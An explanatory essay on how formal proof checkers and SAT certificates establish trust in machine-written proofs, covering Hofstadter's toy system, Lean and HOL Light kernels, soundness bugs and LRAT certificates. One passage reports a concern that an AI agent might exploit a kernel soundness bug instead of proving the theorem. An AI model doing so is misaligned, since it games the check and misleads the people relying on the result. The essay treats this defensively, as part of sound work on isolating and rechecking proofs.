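# Trusting formal proofs written by AI: checking them against fixed rules and keeping the rules fixed

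## What a formal proof is and what a checker certifies

A formal proof is a mathematical proof written out so completely that a computer program can check every step against fixed rules. Mathematicians write ordinary proofs for each other, leaving out steps a trained reader can supply and relying on referees to notice mistakes. Including every step makes a formal proof very long, and for decades formal proofs were rare because they took so much labour to write. In 2026 AI systems began to produce millions of lines of formal proof. Nobody will read that much text, so anyone who wants to rely on the theorem has to rely on the checking program. How far the program's result can be trusted depends on ideas from logic that are older than the electronic computer.

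### A system with one rule

A formal system consists of a language, axioms and derivation rules. The language determines which strings of symbols count as formulas. The axioms are formulas that anyone may write down without justification. The derivation rules, which many textbooks call rules of inference, allow a writer to add a new formula once certain other formulas are written down. A formal proof is a finite list of formulas in which every line either is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by one of the rules. The list proves its last line, and a formula that has a proof is a theorem of the system.

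Douglas Hofstadter invented a very small example for the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, and course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare give its definition. The only symbols are p, q and the hyphen. If x stands for any row of hyphens, then `xp-qx-` is an axiom. The single rule starts from a theorem of the form `xpyqz`, where x, y and z are rows of hyphens, and yields `xpy-qz-`. In other words, it adds one hyphen to the middle group and one to the last. Here is a proof in four lines:

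| Line | Formula | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `--p-q---` | axiom, with x = `--` |
| 2 | `--p--q----` | rule, from line 1 |
| 3 | `--p---q-----` | rule, from line 2 |
| 4 | `--p----q------` | rule, from line 3 |

Line 1 fits the axiom pattern because it has two hyphens before the p, one between the p and the q, and two plus one after the q. Line 2 follows from line 1 by the rule, since the first group is unchanged and the middle and last groups have each gained one hyphen. Lines 3 and 4 pass in the same way. If someone adds a fifth line, `--p----q-----`, a checker rejects the text there. The line is not an axiom, because its middle group has four hyphens, and the rule could produce it only from `--p---q----`, which is not on the list.

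The check consists of comparing strings, so a short program can do it, and it doesn't require knowing what the symbols mean. The natural reading is p as "plus" and q as "equals", which turns line 4 into 2 + 4 = 6.

### Why the rules come first

Alonzo Church explained in *Introduction to Mathematical Logic* (1956) why a mechanical procedure must be able to recognise a proof. He required a formal system to have methods that always settle whether a given symbol belongs to the language, whether a given string is a formula, whether a given formula is an axiom, and whether a proposed step follows the rules. Together, these methods make it possible to settle whether a given list of formulas is a proof. There may be infinitely many axioms, as there are in Hofstadter's system and in Peano arithmetic, the standard axiom system for the whole numbers. In Peano arithmetic, one pattern yields a separate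 axiom for every formula, but recognising an instance of that pattern is still a routine mechanical task, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* points out.

Church argued for the four demands by considering a system that fails them. If somebody puts forward a list of formulas as a proof in such a system, the person addressed, whom Church calls the auditor, has no certain way to tell whether it is one. The auditor may therefore fairly ask for a proof that the list is a proof, and may refuse to be convinced until it arrives. This supplement is really a missing part of the original proof, and the system should have required it from the start. If the auditor cannot recognise the supplement as a proof either, they may ask for a further proof in the same way. Church wrote that "a proof carries final conviction" for a person who accepts the presuppositions,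 and the four demands are meant to preserve that.

The presuppositions are the axioms and rules, and the argument gives someone who rejects them no reason to believe a theorem. They must also be stated before the proof is given, because every statement can be proved in some formal system, namely one that has the statement as an axiom. A prover who could choose the rules after seeing the target could "prove" anything, and the proof would pass every mechanical check. Church even treated a system with one additional axiom or rule as a different language. So "proved" is always short for "proved in this system", and the practical question is whether the axioms and rules are permitted, meaning that the person judging the proof has agreed to accept them.

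### Checking a proof and finding one

Church's demands guarantee a method for recognising proofs, but not one for recognising theorems. Hofstadter's system happens to have both, since a formula is a theorem exactly when the hyphens in its first two groups add up to the number in the third. Systems rich enough for ordinary mathematics have no such test for theorems. They do have a partial method, which the University of Oxford's lecture notes *Formal systems* describe step by step for simple systems. The method is to generate all possible derivations in order of length and stop when the wanted formula appears as a last line. If the formula is a theorem, the search will end. If it isn't, the search may run for ever, so a search that is still running doesn't show whether the formula is a theorem.

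In practice, finding a proof can be much harder than checking it. *The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025) settled all 22,028,942 possible implications between 4,694 simple algebraic laws, and a checker validated every answer. No procedure can decide such questions in general. Automated tools and standard constructions settled the vast majority quickly, but the hardest case took several months to establish and formalise. Its final proof is just over 4,000 lines long, and a machine can check it without the ingenuity needed to find it.

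The more famous case is Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any n greater than 2. Mathematicians looked for a proof for over 350 years. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem*, a prize announced in 1908 drew 621 incorrect attempts in its first year. When Andrew Wiles presented a proof in 1993, expert reviewers worked for two months before a question from one of them exposed a critical gap, which took a year to repair. Checking an ordinary proof is hard because the reader has to reconstruct what the writer left out. A formal proof removes that difficulty. In principle, it also doesn't matter whether a person or a language model wrote the formal proof, because each line either follows by the rules or does not.

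### What one bad rule does

A check of this kind establishes that a text obeys the rules, but not that obeying the rules leads to true statements. That second property is called soundness. A system is sound, under a given reading of its symbols, if all its axioms are true and each rule yields a true conclusion whenever it starts from true premises. Hofstadter's system is sound when read as addition. Its axioms have the form x + 1 = x + 1, which is always true, and its rule preserves truth because if x + y = z, then x + (y + 1) = z + 1. Every line of a proof in the system is therefore true.

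Consistency is weaker than soundness and is defined without reference to truth. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. A system that is sound under an ordinary reading is also consistent, since a statement and its negation cannot both be true. But a consistent system can be unsound. For example, a system with no rules and the single axiom 2 + 2 = 5 is consistent even though its axiom is false.

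Suppose we add a bad rule to Hofstadter's system, one that allows an extra hyphen in the last group alone. Line 1 above then yields `--p-q----`, or 2 + 1 = 4. This is false, but the damage is limited because the system cannot express "not" or "or". For instance, 2 + 2 = 3 still has no proof. Systems strong enough for mathematics lack this protection. Suppose a system of arithmetic correctly proves 2 + 1 ≠ 4, but a bad rule also lets it prove 2 + 1 = 4. Let P be any statement.

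1. 2 + 1 = 4, by the bad rule.
2. 2 + 1 = 4 or P, from line 1, because an "or" statement holds as soon as one part of it does.
3. 2 + 1 ≠ 4, by the good rules.
4. P, from lines 2 and 3, because the first part of line 2 fails and so the other part must hold.

Once a system contains a contradiction, every statement in its language, including both Fermat's Last Theorem and its negation, has a proof that obeys all the rules. Logicians call this the principle of explosion. A proof in such a system is no longer evidence for anything. Checking programs usually have a special formula, False, that stands for a contradiction. A single accepted proof of False is enough to discredit the combination of rules and checker that accepted it.

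This happened to early set theory, which allowed any condition to define a set. In 1901 Bertrand Russell considered the set of all sets that are not elements of themselves, which is an element of itself exactly if it is not. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes the two repairs that followed within the decade. Ernst Zermelo wrote new axioms for set theory that disallow such sets. Russell developed type theory, which gives every object a type and makes the expression defining his set a syntax error. Several of today's proof checkers use type theories descended from Russell's.

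### From source text to kernel

A proof assistant is software for writing and checking formal proofs. Well-known ones are Isabelle, HOL Light, Rocq (until recently called Coq) and Lean, which Leo de Moura introduced in 2013 while at Microsoft. Hales calls Lean the most popular among mathematicians, no doubt partly because of Mathlib, a community library of nearly 300,000 theorems that new proofs can build on. Lean also dominates AI work. The essay *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* ranks it "far and away" first among the tools in the current wave, and de Moura's *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI* lists provers from Harmonic, Axiom, DeepSeek, ByteDance and Mistral among those that work with Lean.

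Nobody writes a serious proof in the bare language of the rules. A user, or an AI system, writes something much shorter, and the proof assistant expands it. A complete Lean proof can look like this:

`example : 2 + 2 ≠ 5 := by decide`

The part before `:=` is the statement. The part after it is an instruction to run `decide`, a procedure that tries to settle the claim by computation. Such procedures are called tactics. *Elaboration and Compilation*, a chapter of Lean's reference manual, describes the steps that follow. A parser turns the characters into a syntax tree. The elaborator then expands abbreviations, works out details the user left implicit (what kind of number 2 is, which addition the plus sign means), runs the tactic, and translates everything into Lean's much simpler core language. The result includes a proof term, the complete proof stored as data. Finally, the kernel, a small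 program, checks the proof term against the rules of the core language. In normal operation, Lean records the theorem only if the kernel accepts it.

The elaborator is large, and users can extend it with their own code, so it surely contains mistakes. But the kernel only checks proof terms, and it rejects any bad term a tactic builds, so a bug in a tactic does not threaten soundness, as the Lean manual explains. Mistakes in the elaborator can still matter because it also translates the statement, and the kernel cannot check that the translation matches what the user meant.

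### What an acceptance depends on

Until recently, people usually understood a proof before a machine checked it. Human researchers took about 20 work-years to formalise Hales's own theorem, the Kepler conjecture on the densest packing of spheres, in some 500,000 lines. In August 2026 Anthropic's Claude, working largely autonomously, wrote a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. The proof has 13 million lines, more than five times as many as Mathlib. According to a companion document from Anthropic, it contains 29,511 theorems and about 533,000 supporting lemmas. Even at one line per second, which is too fast to understand each line, someone reading eight hours a day would need about 450 days to finish it.

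That proof used familiar mathematics, since Claude followed a simplified version of Wiles's argument, but a proof released in November did not. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis made with Claude, with about 17 million lines of Lean and no paper for human readers. Within a day, members of the Lean and Mathlib communities had run their own checks and confirmed that the code proves the Riemann hypothesis as Mathlib states it. For now, the reason to believe the theorem is that a checker accepted it.

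A checker's acceptance of a formal proof establishes the theorem if the formal statement matches what people meant, the proof uses only permitted axioms and rules, and the checker applied those rules correctly.

A checker cannot confirm that a formal statement means what was intended. Hofstadter's system is a small example. According to the Oxford notes, a close variant of it is sound whether q means "equals" or "is at least", so neither the symbols nor the proofs determine which reading is meant. Lean's developers say in their manual that Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, but not that it is the intended statement. A statement can be wrong because of a small error. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false because it doesn't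 exclude zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. For its own proof, Anthropic used a comparison program to confirm that the statement matches the one in Mathlib.

The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem uses only Lean's three standard axioms. A reader can easily list the axioms a proof uses and compare them with the agreed ones. Running the checker does not establish whether the agreed rules are sound. For some reassurance, Hales points to a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner, which showed how to translate a close relative of Lean's type theory into standard set theory with some added axioms about very large infinite sets. People who trust that extended set theory have a reason to trust rules of this kind.

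The checker is itself a program and can have bugs. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that for many years people found very few bugs that affected soundness. Then AI models became very good at finding them, and some people began to wonder whether an AI agent might exploit such a bug instead of proving the theorem. Breitner had not seen an agent try this unless someone asked it to. Lean's developers still advise caution, and in their manual they class every unreviewed AI-written proof as potentially malicious.

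## How proof kernels decide whether a proof is valid

A kernel concentrates trust in one program, so it matters how that program recognises a proof and how it could be bypassed. There are two classic designs. In the LCF design, used by HOL Light and Isabelle, theorems are a protected kind of data that only the kernel can create, so the proof itself doesn't have to be kept. Under the de Bruijn criterion, the proof assistant writes out the complete proof as data, which a small separate program can check at any time. Lean and Rocq do this by producing proof terms.

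### Theorems that only the kernel can create

Robin Milner and colleagues developed the LCF design at Edinburgh in the 1970s. LCF stands for Logic of Computable Functions, the formal system their software supported, but Harrison's *HOL Light* notes that the design works for any logic. An earlier version of the software, written at Stanford, kept whole proofs in memory, which limited their length.

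Milner's solution came from programming languages. A typed language sorts values into types, such as numbers and text, and its compiler rejects any program that uses a value in a way its type forbids. Milner designed ML, a typed language with abstract types. Only the module that defines an abstract type can build values of that type. The kernel of Edinburgh LCF was a module that defined an abstract type called `thm`, short for theorem. Each derivation rule was a function in this module that returned a new `thm`. Other code could call these functions in any order but had no other way to obtain a theorem. In *50 years of proof assistants*, Lawrence Paulson, a Cambridge computer scientist and one of Isabelle's creators, quotes LCF's original developers as writing that this security "releases us from the need to preserve whole proofs".

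HOL Light, which John Harrison wrote in OCaml, a descendant of ML, is a simple example of this design. In Debian's copy of its kernel, *fusion.ml* (2012), a theorem consists of a list of assumptions and a conclusion. Logicians write {A} ⊢ B for "B follows from the assumption A", and ⊢ B if there are no assumptions. One of the rules, `ASSUME`, takes a formula A and returns {A} ⊢ A. Its code checks that A is a proposition rather than, say, a number, and then builds the theorem. The operation that builds it is private to the module, so a user's program that tries to construct a theorem directly won't compile.

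Suppose A and B are any two propositions, and we want to prove that A implies (B implies A). Three calls are enough:

| Line | Call | Theorem returned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `ASSUME A` | {A} ⊢ A |
| 2 | `DISCH B`, applied to line 1 | {A} ⊢ B ⟹ A |
| 3 | `DISCH A`, applied to line 2 | ⊢ A ⟹ (B ⟹ A) |

`DISCH` removes a formula from the assumptions, if it is there, and makes it the "if" part of the conclusion. In line 2, B was not among the assumptions, but the step is still valid because a statement that already holds also holds if B does.

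`DISCH` isn't in HOL Light's kernel. It is a derivable rule, meaning that steps of the existing rules can replace every use of it. HOL Light defines "p implies q" as an abbreviation for "(p and q) is equivalent to p", so `DISCH` only has to prove an equivalence. The call in line 2 expands as follows:

1. Assume B, and combine it with line 1 to get {A, B} ⊢ B ∧ A, where ∧ means "and".
2. Separately assume B ∧ A, and take its first half to get {B ∧ A} ⊢ B.
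3. Each of these theorems has the other's conclusion among its assumptions. A kernel rule, `DEDUCT_ANTISYM_RULE`, merges such a pair into an equivalence and drops the two assumptions. The result is {A} ⊢ (B ∧ A) ⇔ B.
4. By the definition of implication, this is {A} ⊢ B ⟹ A.

We therefore don't need to trust the code for `DISCH`. If it contained a mistake, a kernel function would raise an error, or the call would return a correct theorem other than the intended one. The same holds for much larger procedures, such as Harrison's `REAL_ARITH`, which proves facts about real numbers automatically. It fills several dozen pages, but no bug in it can produce a false theorem.

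After line 3, the computer's memory holds an empty list of assumptions and the formula A ⟹ (B ⟹ A). The theorem contains no record of the calls that made it.

### Proofs that a separate program can check

The de Bruijn criterion is named after the Dutch mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn, whose Automath project began in the late 1960s. In his lecture slides *HOL Light*, Harrison describes the approach as generating proofs that "a simple, separate checker" can certify. Lean and Rocq do this by treating a proposition as a type and a proof of it as a value of that type. The type `A → B` contains the functions that turn any proof of A into a proof of B, so giving such a function proves that A implies B.

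A proof that A implies (B implies A) must accept a proof of A and return a function. That second function must accept a proof of B and return a proof of A. It can simply ignore its input and return the proof of A already at hand. In Lean's notation the proof term is:

`fun (a : A) => (fun (b : B) => a)`

The kernel receives this term along with the claimed statement, `A → (B → A)`. It doesn't search for anything. It computes the type of the term, starting with the innermost part:

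| Part of the term | Variables in force | Computed type | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| `a` | `a : A`, `b : B` | `A` | the type that the variable was declared with |
| `fun (b : B) => a` | `a : A` | `B → A` | input has type `B`, result has type `A` |
| the whole term | none | `A → (B → A)` | input has type `A`, result has type `B → A` |

Finally, the kernel compares the computed type with the claimed one. They match, so it accepts the proof. If the innermost part were `b`, the computed type would be `A → (B → B)` and the kernel would reject the proof.

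This is the same argument as in the LCF version. The variable `a` corresponds to `ASSUME`, and each `fun` corresponds to a call to `DISCH`. But the term still exists after the check, so the proof assistant can save it, and someone else can check it again years later with another program.

The two designs can overlap. Adams (2016), in *Proof Auditing Formalised Mathematics*, counts Rocq as an LCF system too, because its kernel also sits behind an abstract type in a dialect of ML.

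### What each design makes one trust

Harrison says that the validity of a theorem in HOL Light rests on the kernel's primitive rules and on "the correctness of OCaml's type checking etc." The "etc." includes the compiler and the system that manages memory while the program runs. A proof script in HOL Light is itself an OCaml program, and it runs in the same process as the kernel. According to Adams, if the language fails to protect the kernel, a script might be able to alter the statement of a theorem after proving it, or replace a trusted component with another. Such gaps are not unusual in programming languages. A commenter on Hacker News points out that Rust, which is known for its safety, also has holes in its type system.

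The kernel also has a function called `new_axiom`, which turns any proposition into a theorem without proof and adds it to a list. A `thm` value therefore guarantees only that the conclusion follows from the rules, the definitions and whatever is on that list.

There is a practical drawback too, because a theorem exists only inside the session that created it. This affected Hales's formal proof of the Kepler conjecture. According to Adams, the main text alone took about 1.3 billion primitive inference steps, which HOL Light performed without storing. Anyone who wants to recheck them has to rerun some 450,000 lines of script, which took around five hours. Another part of the proof established about 23,000 inequalities, in roughly 600 parallel sessions and 5,000 hours of processing. The session that assembled the final theorem could not import those results as theorems. It assumed them instead,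 and a special routine confirmed that the other sessions had proved them.

Someone judging a stored proof can ignore the software that produced it and trust only the checker. The checker needs a compiler, an operating system and working hardware, but it never has to run the author's code. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) calls this isolation one of the main advantages of proof terms. De Moura was answering a proposal to restrict metaprograms, the code inside a proof file that runs during checking. Restricting them would not be enough, because an attacker can bypass the elaborator completely. The kernel must therefore reject bad terms "on its own, in its own process".

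An ordinary run of Lean doesn't provide this isolation, because the kernel shares a process with the elaborator and the user's metaprograms. To get it, the judge has to export the proof terms and recheck them separately. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes a command in Lean 4.35 that does this, `lake check`. The command exports a development and runs a stand-alone copy of the official kernel on it inside a sandbox, an environment that limits what a program can reach. The release also includes four other kernels, one of them with a proof that it is consistent.

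### What the kernels contain

How much a judge must trust also depends on how much logic the kernel implements. HOL Light uses simple type theory, in which every object has a fixed type, such as number, truth value, or function from numbers to truth values. Most of its ten rules are about equality. One states that everything equals itself, and another lets a writer chain two equations together. According to a comment in the source code, the chaining rule can be derived from the others and is included only for efficiency. Equality is the only logical symbol in the kernel, and HOL Light defines "and", "or", "not" and "for all" in terms of it. The kernel also has two controlled ways to define new symbols and types. The web page *Let there be HOL Light* presents a version of this core in about a page.

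Lean and Rocq use dependent type theory, in which a type can mention values. For example, "lists of length n" is a type for every number n. Their kernels are much larger. In *Trusted codebase size* (Dvořák, 2025), a Lean user asked how many lines of code one has to trust. The mathematician Floris van Doorn replied with rough estimates of 20,000 lines for Lean's own kernel and 6,000 to 8,000 for each of two external checkers, nanoda and lean4lean. He added that Lean's developers had not tried to make the kernel as small as possible, and that there is no sharp line between the kernel and the rest of the code.

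| | HOL Light | Lean |
|---|---|---|
| Axioms | extensionality, choice, infinity | propositional extensionality, quotients, choice |
| Data types such as numbers and lists | users define them outside the kernel | the kernel accepts declarations of them |
| Universe levels | none | the kernel compares them |
| Computation | one elementary step of applying a function | evaluation of whole programs |
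| Arithmetic | proofs built from the basic rules | built in |
| Lines of code | 671 with comments (2012 release) | about 20,000 (2025 estimate) |

The two systems have the same number of axioms, so the number of axioms is a poor measure of how much one has to trust. Most of the difference comes from four features built into Lean, and Rocq has its own versions of them.

**Inductive types.** A user declares a data type by listing the ways to construct its values. A natural number, for example, is either zero or the successor of a natural number. Lean's kernel uses this declaration to generate a principle for doing induction and defining functions on the type. A declaration therefore acts like a new axiom, and some declarations would make the logic inconsistent. One example is a type T whose values are each built from a function of type `T → False`, which amounts to a proof that T has no values.

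1. Given any value of T, take out the function it was built from and apply it to that same value. The result is a proof of False.
2. Step 1 describes a function of type `T → False`, so T has no values.
3. But such a function is exactly what it takes to build a value of T. Build one, and apply step 1 to it.

This is close to Russell's paradox. The kernel prevents it with a positivity check, which rejects a declaration if one of the new type's constructors takes a function whose input is that type. The check is harder for nested types, such as a tree in which each node holds a list of trees. In January 2026, *Nested Inductive Types for Rocq and Lean* described both systems' support for nested types as inadequate.

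**Universe levels.** In dependent type theory, types are values and so have types of their own. A type of all types, including itself, would allow another contradiction. Lean therefore arranges types in levels, each belonging to the next one up, and the kernel must determine whether one level expression is less than or equal to another.

**Computation during comparison.** The proof of `2 + 2 ≠ 5` in the previous section used the procedure `decide`. Its proof term contains no arithmetic. The proof is valid only if the procedure returns "true" for this statement, so the kernel runs the procedure to check. The kernel can then accept the proof because a term of type X also has type Y if X and Y are equal by computation. This rule keeps proofs short, since nobody has to write down the intermediate steps. HOL Light's kernel does almost no evaluation, so a similar proof there consists of many calls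 to the basic rules.

Computation also complicates Church's demand that a program can always settle whether a text is a proof. *Don't trust, verify* (Broekhoff, 2025), a set of slides on Lean's guarantees, gives examples showing that no program can decide equality by computation in general. Lean's kernel uses an approximation instead, which can confirm that X equals Y and that Y equals Z, yet fail to confirm that X equals Z. The kernel therefore rejects some proofs that Lean's rules on paper allow, which is inconvenient but doesn't let in false theorems. Spelling out the middle step usually repairs such a proof. The Lean Kernel Arena, a public test suite for Lean checkers, includes such cases and lets a checker either accept or reject them.

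To do arithmetic quickly, Lean's kernel stores numbers compactly and calculates with a library for large numbers, which makes that library part of the trusted base. If the kernel instead stored every number as a chain of successors starting at zero, one million would be a term with a million layers.

Lean's history suggests that such features carry a risk. Broekhoff reproduces a paper by Mario Carneiro, who wrote the first complete mathematical description of Lean's rules. Lean's designers wanted a simpler kernel than Rocq's, where they had seen interactions among many features cause soundness bugs. Nobody reported a soundness bug in the kernel during Lean 3's lifetime. Lean 4 extended the kernel with fast arithmetic, nested inductive types and a direct way to read the fields of a record, and these changes introduced some soundness bugs. Carneiro regards most of the additions as mere abbreviations.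 Nested inductive types are an exception, and because of them Carneiro's earlier proof that Lean's rules are consistent no longer applied directly. More people were using Lean 4 and looking for faults in it, so the added features may not fully explain the difference in reported bugs.

### Paulson's case for a smaller kernel

In July 2026 a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers, passed both Lean's kernel and an outdated version of nanoda. *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson, 2026) argued that the cause went beyond a single bug. It argued that Lean and Rocq put far too much in the kernel, the part that must be correct, for the sake of stored proofs that nobody needs.

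The argument against storing proofs starts from Milner's design, which made it unnecessary half a century ago. Stored proofs also use a lot of memory. The exported proofs of Mathlib, Lean's main library, take up 5.9 gigabytes in the Lean Kernel Arena's test suite. Paulson (2026) adds in *Why not just use Lean?* that Lean and Rocq both have a kind of proposition for which all proofs count as equal, so the mathematics doesn't depend on which proof the system keeps. Supporters reply that an independent checker can recheck a stored proof. Paulson compared this practice to towing a spare car everywhere in case of a breakdown, then finding that the spare doesn't work either. He knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a soundness error that a kernel had missed.

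Paulson also argues against building more assumptions into a kernel than it needs. Bertrand Russell wrote in 1919 that postulating what we want has "the advantages of theft over honest toil". On this view, a kernel that accepts inductive types and recursive functions as basic is postulating them. Simple type theory and set theory can construct them from much less, which makes their existence a theorem.

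For example, the set of even numbers can be defined inductively by two clauses: 0 is even, and n + 2 is even whenever n is.

1. Define an operation F on sets of numbers. For any set S, let F(S) contain 0 and every number n + 2 with n in S.
2. Prove that F is monotone, meaning that enlarging S never removes anything from F(S).
3. Form the intersection of all sets S for which F(S) is contained in S. A general theorem about monotone operations shows that this intersection is the smallest set that F leaves unchanged. It is the set of even numbers.
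4. The induction principle follows. If a property holds of 0 and passes from n to n + 2, the numbers with that property form one of the sets in step 3, so they include every even number.

If someone tries this with a self-contradictory declaration, step 2 fails because F won't be monotone. The kernel needs no special check, because the user's software cannot find the required proof. Recursive functions work similarly. An equation such as f(n) = f(n) + 1 would yield 0 = 1 if a kernel accepted it as a definition. In Isabelle, the software must prove that a function satisfying the equations exists, normally by showing that each recursive call reduces some quantity that cannot decrease for ever. No such proof is possible for this equation.

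Users don't have to do any of this by hand. Berghofer and Wenzel's *Inductive datatypes in HOL* describes software for Isabelle that builds data types and recursive functions entirely by definition, including types that refer to each other and types with infinitely many branches. Writing such software is tedious, and Paulson concedes that it "really is like breaking rocks", but a mistake in it can't make the system inconsistent.

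Paulson acknowledges that systems built on the LCF design can still have soundness bugs. Isabelle has had some, and another could turn up at any time. To readers who care most about soundness, he recommends HOL Light, its relative HOL4, or Candle, a verified version of HOL Light.

### What a larger kernel buys

De Moura's postmortem, published two days after Paulson's post, confirms that the bug was in the handling of nested inductive types, one of the features that Paulson would move out of the kernel. Its evidence on independent checkers, however, goes against Paulson's argument. A researcher at OpenAI used an AI system specialised in security to look for further faults and found several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, all of which the independent checker nanoda caught. These mistakes came from a deliberate search and not from proofs that anyone had relied on, but they show an independent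 checker catching what the kernel missed, which Paulson had not seen before.

Rich kernels exist mainly to keep stored proofs to a manageable size. Andrej Bauer, a mathematician at the University of Ljubljana, argued on the blog Mathematics and Computation (2016) that proofs should be reproducible and easy to communicate, and therefore digital and not prohibitively large. If the kernel can compute, a proof can leave out every step that computation will reproduce, steps it would otherwise have to record. The 1.3 billion steps of the Kepler proof indicate how large such a record could get. One of the Hacker News commenters wrote that HOL Light "gets away with a lot" because it only has to deliver theorems.

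In a 2016 post on Mathematics and Computation, Bauer went further and proposed that proof checkers allow general computation inside the trusted core. Part of his reasoning was that anyone who uses a proof checker already trusts a computer to compute. That argument is reasonable for hardware but weaker for the kernel's evaluator, which is extra code that someone has to write correctly.

Lean and Rocq users also want definitions that run. When Isabelle constructs a function, it proves that the function exists, but the construction doesn't provide a quick way to calculate its values. In Lean, the definition that a theorem is about can also be an ordinary program. de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, describes how a general-purpose AI translated zlib, a widely used compression library, from C into Lean and ran its tests. The AI then proved the Lean code correct for every possible input, without having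 to translate it into another form for the proof.

This advantage is smaller than it appears. Isabelle can also generate programs from definitions, without storing proofs, and the Kepler project used this to produce a list of around 20,000 graphs. Anyone relying on such a program has to trust the generator and a compiler, but running a Lean program at full speed also means trusting Lean's compiler, whose output the kernel doesn't check. The rich kernel's real advantage is that a proof can use computation and the kernel itself can confirm the result.

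Whether to store proofs and how much to build into the kernel are partly separate decisions. A version of HOL Light mentioned in its source code records proofs, so a system can combine ten simple rules with proofs that others can recheck, though the proofs are much longer. One Hacker News commenter wondered whether a system like Lean could manage with an evaluator as basic as HOL Light's and do the rest outside the kernel. With AI systems that write proof software quickly, Paulson's honest toil may take less effort than it did when Lean's designers made their choice.

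Paulson's post does not discuss the isolation that stored proofs allow, which matters most when an untrusted AI system wrote the proof.

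## Certificates: checking the answer of a solver nobody trusts

A judge who has a stored proof can check it and ignore the software that produced it. The same idea lets people rely on answers from solvers, programs that search for answers automatically and are usually far too complicated to trust. A SAT solver takes a formula made of true-or-false variables and determines whether it is satisfiable, meaning that some assignment of values makes it true. Engineers and mathematicians often translate a question into a formula so that a satisfying assignment would represent a fault in a chip or a counterexample to a conjecture, and they hope the solver will find the formula unsatisfiable.

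A "satisfiable" answer is easy to check, because the solver prints an assignment that anyone can substitute into the formula. An "unsatisfiable" answer has no such assignment, so it must be checked another way. One option is to prove the solver itself correct, but *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (Cruz-Filipe, Marques-Silva and Schneider-Kamp, 2016) points out that fast solvers depend on low-level optimisations that are extremely hard to verify, and that the verified solvers of the time were much slower. It is more practical to have the solver output a certificate, which is data that a simpler program can use to confirm the answer. A bug in the solver may then leave the user without an answer, but it can't make a correct checker accept a wrong one.

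### Four clauses and a two-line certificate

SAT solvers work on lists of clauses. A clause joins variables or negated variables, called literals, with "or", and a satisfying assignment has to make every clause true. Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, illustrates certificates with four clauses, here with the variables a and b:

1. a or b
2. a or not b
3. not a or b
4. not a or not b

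Each of the four possible assignments makes one of these clauses false, so the formula is unsatisfiable. With a thousand variables, there are too many assignments to try. A certificate instead lists new clauses, each of which the checker can confirm from earlier ones, and ends with the empty clause, which has no literals and so cannot be true. For this formula, two new clauses are enough, "a" and then the empty clause.

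To confirm the clause "a", the checker assumes its negation and looks for a conflict:

1. Assume not a.
2. The first literal of clause 1 is now false, so clause 1 forces b.
3. Both literals of clause 2 are now false, which is a conflict.

Every assignment that satisfies the four clauses therefore makes a true, and the checker adds "a" to the list as clause 5. The empty clause has nothing to negate, so the checker starts from the clauses alone:

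1. Clause 5 forces a.
2. Clause 3 then forces b.
3. Both literals of clause 4 are now false, which is a conflict.

A clause with only one literal left that could be true is called a unit clause, and following the forced values from clause to clause is unit propagation. In the LRAT format, which writes 1 for a, 2 for b, a minus sign for "not" and 0 for the end of a list, the whole certificate is:

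`5 1 0 1 2 0`
`6 0 5 3 4 0`

The first line gives the new clause's number, its single literal, and the clauses the checker must use, in order. The second line does the same for the empty clause. If a faulty solver left out the first line and tried to derive the empty clause from clauses 1 and 2 alone, the checker would reject the certificate, because clause 1 would still have two open literals and so force neither of them.

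### What the hints save

The clause numbers at the end of each line are hints. DRAT, an older format that many solvers support, has no hints, so a DRAT checker has to search the formula for clauses that force a variable's value. One step can involve thousands of forced values. *Efficient Certified RAT Verification* (Cruz-Filipe, Heule and colleagues, 2016), which introduced LRAT, identifies this search as the part of checking that takes the most computation.

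Cruz-Filipe, Marques-Silva and Schneider-Kamp measured how much hints speed up checking with GRIT, the forerunner of LRAT. On 280 proofs from solver competitions, their C program checked the hinted versions in 14 minutes, while the standard DRAT checker, drat-trim, took about 30 hours. A complete GRIT checker fits in 25 lines of Python.

This comparison leaves out the work of finding the hints, which a modified drat-trim had done beforehand. With that work included, the first version of the verified checker took 2.8 times as long as drat-trim alone on the 260 proofs it finished. The hints mainly reduce the amount of code that must be trusted, because they move the search out of the checker and into a program that is allowed to be wrong. A wrong hint makes the check fail, and the verified checker's correctness theorem covers every possible certificate, including a malicious one. Solvers have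 since begun producing the hints themselves. *Streaming LRAT Certificates into Lean Theorems* (Szeider, 2026) uses CaDiCaL, a solver that writes LRAT directly while it runs.

Certificates also contain deletion lines, which instruct the checker to drop clauses that later steps don't need. The checker can carry these out without testing them, since removing a constraint never makes a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable. Deletions greatly reduce the memory the checker needs. In a 491-gigabyte certificate that Szeider examined, the clauses in use at any time never exceeded 0.2% of all clauses added.

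### Adding a clause that does not follow

Some techniques that speed up solvers add clauses that do not follow from the existing ones. If a problem is symmetric, for instance, a solver may fix one choice arbitrarily to avoid searching mirror images of the same case. DRAT and LRAT allow such clauses through a stronger kind of step called RAT (resolution asymmetric tautology). A RAT step can rule out some satisfying assignments, but it never makes a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable.

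Making b true satisfies clauses 1 and 3, "a or b" and "not a or b", whatever the value of a. The clause "a" therefore doesn't follow from these two clauses alone. Adding it to them is still safe, because both can also be satisfied with a true.

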